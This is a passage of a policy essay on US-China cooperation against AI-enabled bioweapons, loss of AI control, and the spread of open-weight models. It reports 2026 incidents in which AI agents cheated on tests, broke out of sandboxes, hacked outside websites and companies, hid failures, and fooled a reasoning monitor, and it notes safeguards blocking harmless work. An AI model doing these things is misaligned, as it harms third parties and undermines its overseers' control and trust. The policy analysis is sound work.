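Companies have to decide how dangerous a new model is before anyone can run an eight-week trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace, or greatly speed up, the experts needed to create novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, because the model's failures limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic had concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden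 jump in ability.

Anthropic's CB-1 rating does not contradict the laboratory trial, because it is a decision to take precautions, which the company can make without proof that novices would succeed. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

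Such safeguards also obstruct ordinary science. In August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% because they had stopped too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also see who is misusing it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, counts five suspected attempts at gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.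 The suspects were trained scientists with links to states, whereas Friedman imagines amateurs in a cave.

### Chinese models and open weights

The fullest public evidence on a Chinese model's biological safeguards is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but far more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct.

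The comparison was also uneven. CAISI ran the American models with their makers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its own service. An attacker could run GLM-5.2 the same way. They could also retrain it to stop refusing, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

Chinese and American models appear to have similar scientific knowledge. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Exam scores are a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a laboratory, but the result suggests that a determined group that lost access to one company's service could soon get general scientific knowledge from another.

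Evidence on other Chinese models is patchy. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the hacking abilities of a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested China's DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested recent models under a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It could not rule out that most of them had reached the framework's "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, the level that calls for stronger safeguards.

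American companies also publish model weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk of its open-weight model Beam as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. A small planning trial with novices found no statistically significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3. Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, but deferred filtering training data for particular kinds of harm until future models. Its standard requires only that a new model be no more dangerous than those already available, so a careless release in either country weakens the requirement for the next company.

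The premise that neither country can prevent the harm alone is strongest for this threat. Neither government can recall the weights of the other country's models, such as China's GLM-5.2 or the American model Beam. But a model can't supply a laboratory or a pathogen, and each government can police access to those on its own territory. Each can also watch for outbreaks and stockpile medicines on its own. But neither can police laboratories and suppliers in the other country, where an attack on it might begin.

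### Screening DNA orders and other joint steps

Researchers often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening is therefore useful whichever AI model an attacker has used, if the attacker needs to buy DNA. It works badly if only some suppliers do it, because a customer rejected by one company can try another abroad.

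In 2024, the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025, and that July his AI Action Plan called for an enforceable rule instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. The framework and the plan both apply to institutions that receive federal money, which leaves out many private buyers.

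China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, and it forbids individuals to own these items. The law does not explicitly require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Some large suppliers in China and the United States screen voluntarily through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

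A common minimum standard would take up suppliers' staff time, delay some customers' orders and reduce customers' privacy, but it would reveal almost nothing about either country's AI. It would also solve a commercial problem, since a country that tightens its rules alone may lose orders to laxer suppliers elsewhere. The two governments are therefore in something like an assurance game, in which each would accept the burden if the other did. Neither would have to show the other its customers' orders, because each could enforce the standard at home and test the other's enforcement by placing harmless trial orders.

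Screening will need regular improvement, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert in tests of evading screening. Each government would gain if the other closed a weakness in its screening, but describing the weakness could help an attacker, so the two governments would have to limit such exchanges to a few specialists.

Shared test methods would let both countries measure the danger in the same way. They could agree on how to recruit participants, what to compare AI with and how to score the results. The United States would reveal something about which abilities worry it, while China would have to accept tests on which its companies' models currently look weak. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments already share methods for evaluating AI, so much of the American contribution exists.

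Sharing warnings about plots gives away less AI advantage than the other steps, though a warning might expose an informant or an intercepted message. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the incident channel agreed in September as little more than an open line between the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, and calls for a proper early-warning system. Two senior economic officials could pass on news of a suspected biological plot, but they would need virologists and public health officials to judge it quickly and tell them what to do.

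### Unequal exposure, dangerous test results and state weapons programmes

The two countries may not feel equally exposed. Chinese officials might think that terrorists are likelier to strike the United States, or trust their own ability to lock down cities. Americans might trust their drug companies to produce a vaccine first. Either belief would weaken a government's interest in expensive measures, but only an extreme version would rule out cheap ones. In the earlier example, a warning was worth 0.03 to the government sending it and cost 0.001. If that government expected to suffer only a tenth of the harm, the warning would still be worth 0.003, three times its cost. But the government would refuse a measure with the same benefit that cost 0.01, so its more exposed rival might have to pay for part of it or offer something in return.

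Test results can be dangerous because a list of a model's correct answers could serve as a manual. Governments can avoid much of this danger by exchanging only methods and overall scores, which fits the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to withhold sensitive details. CAISI published how often GLM-5.2 answered its biology questions but kept the questions private. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in virus and had biosecurity and national security experts approve publication, so other researchers can learn from the study's design without learning how to make a weapon.

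SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) offers another template for such exchanges. Its 542 test prompts fall into three tiers: topics that almost nobody should get help with, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. The US and China could compare which topics they would put in each tier without exchanging the most dangerous prompts. They would also have to test repeatedly, since SecureBio found that the same AI model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

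Developers also have a political reason to withhold results, because a rival can use them against them. An article from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese models, calls Chinese safeguards consistently weak, and urges the United States to "take direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A Chinese company that read this would see little reason to disclose its failures voluntarily. It could more easily agree to compare methods, or to publish scores for its own models if the American side did the same.

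The hardest objection to answer is that each country suspects the other of state weapons work. Another report from CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese AI systems "raise concerns about biological weapons development". The US State Department has for years questioned whether China fully dismantled an old weapons programme, and Chinese officials have repeatedly demanded inspections of Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research site in Maryland. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. The same knowledge can be used to develop vaccines, defend against an attack or prepare one, so neither government can easily prove that it has no weapons programme.

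Cooperation against terrorists doesn't require proof that neither country has a secret biological weapons programme. A state with such a programme has its own scientists and can make its own DNA, so it would lose little from rules that stop a private group from buying it. It would also have good reason to keep such weapons from people it doesn't control. Washington and Beijing could therefore adopt a standard for screening DNA orders and exchange warnings, even if each still suspected the other's military laboratories.

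This answer works less well where states and private groups overlap. If a warning concerned scientists with ties to the receiving government, as in the cases that Anthropic disclosed, that government might protect them and use the warning to learn how the sender had caught them. Joint inquiries into individual laboratories and any exchange of detailed research on pathogens would face the same problem. Common screening rules would largely avoid it, because each country would enforce them on its own suppliers.

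## AI systems that escape human control

The danger of an AI system escaping human control is harder for the United States and China to manage jointly than the threat from terrorists, who are outsiders both governments want to stop. Such a system would probably come from a leading American or Chinese laboratory, which its own government is counting on to stay ahead. The events of 2026 have made the danger of an escape much less hypothetical.

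### Degrees of losing control

These systems are mostly agents, AI models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing code or using websites. In the mildest failures, an agent goes beyond its task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that meet an obstacle, hide their failure and do things nobody asked for without reporting them. It is more serious when an agent acts inside somebody else's computer systems. The most serious failure would be a loss of control that people could not reverse, for instance because a system had copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach.

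AI agents have repeatedly exceeded their tasks and entered outsiders' systems, but there has been no lasting loss of control, which is what the term means in its full sense. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, assessed how close the leading companies were to such a loss in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's assessment, agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

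The summer's incidents came after that assessment and offer evidence both for and against it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server. When staff rebuilt the server in July and unknowingly wiped the messages, the agents soon found another way to leave messages. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But they were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop the tests and lock away the main model's weights.

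### The incidents of 2026

Most of the known incidents began in cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target, usually with the model's normal safeguards off. The test environment is normally sealed off from the internet, but in some cases a mistake left it connected, and in others the model found a way out.

| Developer | Who was harmed | Who disclosed it | Did the harm cross a border? |
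|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (spring) | A German wiki | Reuters | Yes, from the United States to Germany |
| OpenAI (July) | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The main victim is American |
| Anthropic (four cases) | Several organisations | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Meta | One company | Meta | Unclear |
| Google | Three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* | Unclear |
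| Moonshot AI | No known victim | Frontier Security, an American firm | No |

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin had reached some of its internal data and credentials. It found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents responsible were its own, and later added that they had used accounts on four other services.

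The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of their behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the marking would also check how they had found it. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alert in early July didn't grasp the significance. The company connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July.

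The German case came to light even more slowly. Reuters broke the story on 4 September (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*), and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Members of the European Parliament then urged the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report on themselves (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). Researchers soon found that the agents had reached at least a dozen other websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

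After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing.

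Anthropic initially thought the first three cases were closer to operational mistakes than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September, it had found a fourth case and changed its assessment, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though without coordinating with other agents or hiding what they did. In a simulation of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

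Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported another case involving Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini among the models that exceeded the intended scope of their tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. In Meta's case, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

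In a milder case, Frontier Security was running Kimi K3, a model made by China's Moonshot AI, in a test environment that AISI had developed. The model got online, found the answer key and copied the solution without hacking anyone, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Frontier Security still considered the model's cyber controls insufficient. But Frontier Security also warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

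American AI systems have far more recorded incidents than Chinese ones, but this may mostly reflect who has been looking rather than which systems are more dangerous. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents, but the four companies METR assessed are all American. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that Chinese agents have also learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure. A laboratory may report no incidents because it is careful or because it hasn't searched its records. Anthropic didn't find its earliest case, which dates from January, until August.

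### Why this danger is shared differently

Loss of control differs from terrorism as a shared threat because it exposes each country to accidents in the other's laboratories, much as a country downwind is exposed to its neighbour's reactor. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over a German wiki that had no part in the company's work. The best-documented victims are American and German, so an accident that spreads between the United States and China remains a forecast. It is a plausible one, because OpenAI's agents went wherever seemed likely to have something useful.

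Governments have the least evidence about the AI failures that most need joint management. A developer can deal with an agent that cheats on a test. If an agent breaks into a foreign company, two governments are involved, but existing laws and ordinary security work may be enough. Only a system that nobody could shut down would threaten both countries enough that either might slow its own AI development to prevent it, and no such system has appeared yet.

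Escaped agents could also cause a dangerous misunderstanding. For five days in July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but didn't know whose they were. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing might have mistaken an American company's accident for an American attack. Washington could make the same mistake about a Chinese system. A prompt explanation through the incident channel agreed in September could prevent this, and it would reveal little that the victim wouldn't soon discover anyway.

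But a government can explain only what its companies know and are willing to tell it. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect the first signs of trouble with an attack on another company, and Reuters had to uncover the German case. Each government could require its own companies to search for such incidents and report them quickly, because without those reports it would often have nothing to share through the channel.

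The response to the July attack also depended on a Chinese model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the material because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), that model had astonished Silicon Valley in June by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to be as capable as those behind the break-in soon. Accidents on that scale would then be possible in either country.

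### What scientists from both countries have said together

Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. OpenAI's agents have carried out a cyberattack that no human ordered, though it is debatable whether the damage was serious enough to cross the second red line.

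*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out a research agenda for addressing such concerns. Scholars from Berkeley, MIT and Beijing's Tsinghua University helped plan it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore in April 2025. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The agenda covers assessing risks (including loss of control), building trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems after release so that people can intervene.

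Song and colleagues also identify "areas of mutual interest", in which rivals would gain by sharing their work. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information. They argue that no country benefits from AI incidents because everyone would be harmed. That is surely true of a lasting loss of control, but a competitor may welcome a smaller accident if it embarrasses or delays the company responsible. The contributors spoke only for themselves and did not discuss policy, so their agreement doesn't commit either government to anything.

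Experts can agree on what to study even when they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In the surveys used for Roussel and colleagues' model of the AI race, about half or more of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 10%, and the rest put it at 10% or higher.

Interpretations of the 2026 incidents differ. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic considered its own cases serious but saw them as more severe versions of known faults. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

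If Martin is right, better security practice would prevent most such accidents. But monitoring may not keep working as models improve. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. However, another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated.

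### Which safety research the rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any proposed cooperation on AI safety research. Would it advance AI capabilities everywhere? Would it help a rival catch up? Would it expose sensitive information? And would it give a partner an opportunity to do harm? They apply these questions to four areas: verification, protocols (agreed procedures, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluations (tests of models). Their answers are roughly as follows:

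| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Unlikely if checks cover only agreed facts | Possible, for example during inspections | Hidden flaws could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, though states may skew standards |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse or hidden flaws |
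| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible if methods reveal how to get more from a model | Depends on the subject | Possible in joint tests |

These answers explain why they prefer verification and protocols, though they don't rule out the other two. They did not try to measure how much good each would do. Protocols score well partly because they record what both sides already know, so the safest research to share may also be some of the least valuable.

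The ranking also has some useful exceptions. Testing the systems that monitor and control AI falls under infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think it avoids the main risks of testing the models themselves. Martin also found monitoring lacking in 2026. A common definition of an AI incident, which falls under protocols, would be useful immediately. Two governments that exchange warnings need to agree on whether to send one both when a model copies an answer key, as Kimi K3 did, and when agents break into a company, as OpenAI's did.

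Rivals can share such work without a joint project. Anthropic published its finding about the misled monitor and a transcript of the incident, so a Chinese laboratory can check its own monitors for the same weakness. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have also written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

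One objection is that safety research can speed up the race. An agent that doesn't cheat or conceal its failures is safer, but customers can also trust it with longer and more valuable jobs. If both countries gained equally from a shared method, the leader would keep its lead, but both would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. This is a good reason to be cautious about sharing training methods, but a much weaker reason to avoid agreeing on incident definitions or common standards for protecting model weights. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could develop such standards while keeping each company's defences secret.

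Another objection is that each side may notice only the other's recklessness. American officials can cite Frontier Security's criticism of Kimi K3, while Chinese officials can quote OpenAI's account of its own agents. A tester trusted by both sides would make this harder. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing frontier AI depends on technically credible institutions such as AISI rather than on competition. AISI has tested both Mythos 5 and Kimi K3, but it examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities jointly with CAISI, so Beijing may not consider it neutral.

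Outside investigators also need close access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Neither government is likely to give the other's investigators similar access.

Mutual blame is a much bigger obstacle to limiting AI development than to sharing safety methods. A government that considers its rival careless has more reason to help it become careful, because it could suffer from the rival's accidents. The United States could share the basic design of permissive action links without first deciding that Soviet officers were as careful as its own. But the recipient has to believe the help is genuine. A Chinese developer might suspect a hidden flaw in American monitoring software, and an American developer would be just as wary of Chinese software. Bucknall and colleagues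 suggest publishing the code for verification tools and paying outsiders who find flaws in it, and developers could do the same for monitoring software.

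## The spread of dangerous AI to third parties

The United States and China can deter each other, but terrorists and criminals are harder to deter because they are harder to find and have less to lose. Both governments therefore benefit if these groups cannot obtain the most dangerous AI capabilities. They also have some reason to keep those capabilities from other states, since each new competitor makes it harder for Washington and Beijing to sustain restraint toward each other.

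US and Chinese interests overlap less when the third party is a state. Washington would want to keep a powerful hacking model from North Korea, China's treaty ally, and Beijing might want to keep one from Japan, a US treaty ally. The two governments would find it much easier to agree on a joint policy aimed at private groups.

### A plan modelled on nuclear nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. They consider "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, too unpredictable to deter this way, so they want to limit what these actors can do.

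They start with chips, which they would treat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also calculate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut itself down if it were in the wrong one.

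Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against a superpower's intelligence services. Defences strong enough to stop a superpower could take years to build and would drive away foreign talent, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists could then use the model indefinitely. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

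The remaining safeguards apply to models that people use through a company's service. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter questions and answers, and verify the identity of scientists who need fuller access. Governments would test these protections, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

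Each government could impose the rules on weights and safeguards on its own companies without giving the other much advantage. Chip tracking is more contentious. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China, so Beijing would probably see an American tracking system as part of the chip export controls. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that American care with chips would encourage China to guard its own, much as Washington wants Moscow to keep track of its uranium. China could track its chips in its own register, without giving Washington the ability to shut down Chinese data centres.

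### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

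Two other estimates cover general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average from Epoch AI, a research group.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
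| Epoch AI, in Mozilla, September 2026 | General | Average | About 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, while the later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Index scores can also overstate a model's ability. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind on release, but *On Kimi K3*, by Mowshowitz, estimates at least four months and probably six. Mowshowitz also suspects that the model did better on benchmarks than in practice.

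A model can be dangerous even if it trails the leading models. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Yet in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but many small businesses don't either. AISI estimates that a run of the same exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

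### Four routes to third parties

Dangerous AI spreads to third parties fastest through **published weights**. Washington and Beijing could together prevent most of this spread, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese or American. They could forbid their companies to publish the weights of models whose hacking or biological abilities exceed an agreed level. Such a rule would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and it would work only until a developer in a third country could train an equally capable model.

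Chip controls would do little to stop people using published weights. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so holding them in memory would take at least twenty AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Friedman's two guys in a cave with a laptop would not have that hardware, but a criminal gang could rent it.

**Theft** can spread a model that its developer never meant to release. Each government can make its own companies guard their model weights, and the two could agree on security standards or warn each other about criminals who target laboratories. They are unlikely to stop spying on each other, and the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies partly on such spying. A state that stole a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so spying between the two matters less for proliferation than one might expect, although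 a single leak could undo all the protection.

**Distillation**, which trains one model on another's answers, requires no break-in. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the distillation accusation in K3's poor hacking results. One possible explanation is that Fable's safeguards block dangerous requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder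 to extract.

A distilled model is attractive to criminals because it lacks the filters that the original developer runs on its servers. But the two governments would find distillation harder to stop jointly than the other ways dangerous AI spreads, because it is mainly an American grievance and China would gain little by agreeing to rules against it. Companies can close suspicious accounts on their own, but each stronger model they sell can be copied too.

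**Falling training costs** can make dangerous AI available to third parties, and no agreement can permanently prevent this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the company's previous generation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. If efficiency improved that much every year, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost a tenth as much in two and a half years. Chip tracking would then have to cover ever smaller groups of chips.

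Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation only delays the spread of dangerous AI, and they say governments should use the time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. If the United States and China together delayed that spread by six months, a country that used the time to repair its hospitals' computers would therefore benefit much more than one that did nothing.

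### Proliferation or access

US and Chinese officials may view the release of an open-weight model differently, the former as proliferation and the latter as wider access. China leads in open-weight models and promotes them as a public good. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish their weights, because customers can then supply the chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

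American officials have not settled whether they object to all open-weight models or only to Chinese ones. In July, they were considering procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also examined putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to access their technology. It had not done so by mid-October, Zhou notes. The White House also left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

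In November, officials discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The requirement would affect Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Alibaba might lose some customers, but disclosure would not keep dangerous models from terrorists. Bessent wants more American open models, which terrorists could download as easily as Chinese ones.

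Such policies make it easy for Beijing to dismiss the American concern. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who attribute the reported moves to US fear of losing a technological monopoly. These experts would find it harder to object to a limit that applied equally to Moonshot and Amazon.

Beijing worries about proliferation. On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry cited the risk of losing control over technologies and "their improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software. It would also ban exports of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40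 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Like the American controls, the draft is partly meant to keep valuable technology at home.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. For other open-source exports, it promises simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source release, the main route of spread, therefore stays open for now, but licensing could give Beijing a legal way to stop a particularly dangerous release. Chinese authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

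### The test case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A week after Beijing published the draft, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed hacking material from the model's training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but had kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

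| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the model's hacking ability seems to come from its general programming skill, which Moonshot kept because customers want it.

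Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking material, though this takes more work than removing a trained refusal. The company's promise sets no fixed limit, because as closed models get better at hacking, open models can become more dangerous without extending the frontier.

Even so, a Chinese company gave up some performance for a reason that American officials share, without an agreement with Washington requiring it. It may have wanted to anticipate Beijing's new rules or ease American pressure, but whatever the motive, the released model is less capable of hacking. Washington could respond by asking American developers of open-weight models to similarly reduce their models' hacking ability and report the results on a common test, since Moonshot's 81% can't be compared with an American company's score on a different one. Companies in both countries could use ExploitBench,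 a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University on which UK AISI and CAISI have already tested K3.

### A cartel of two

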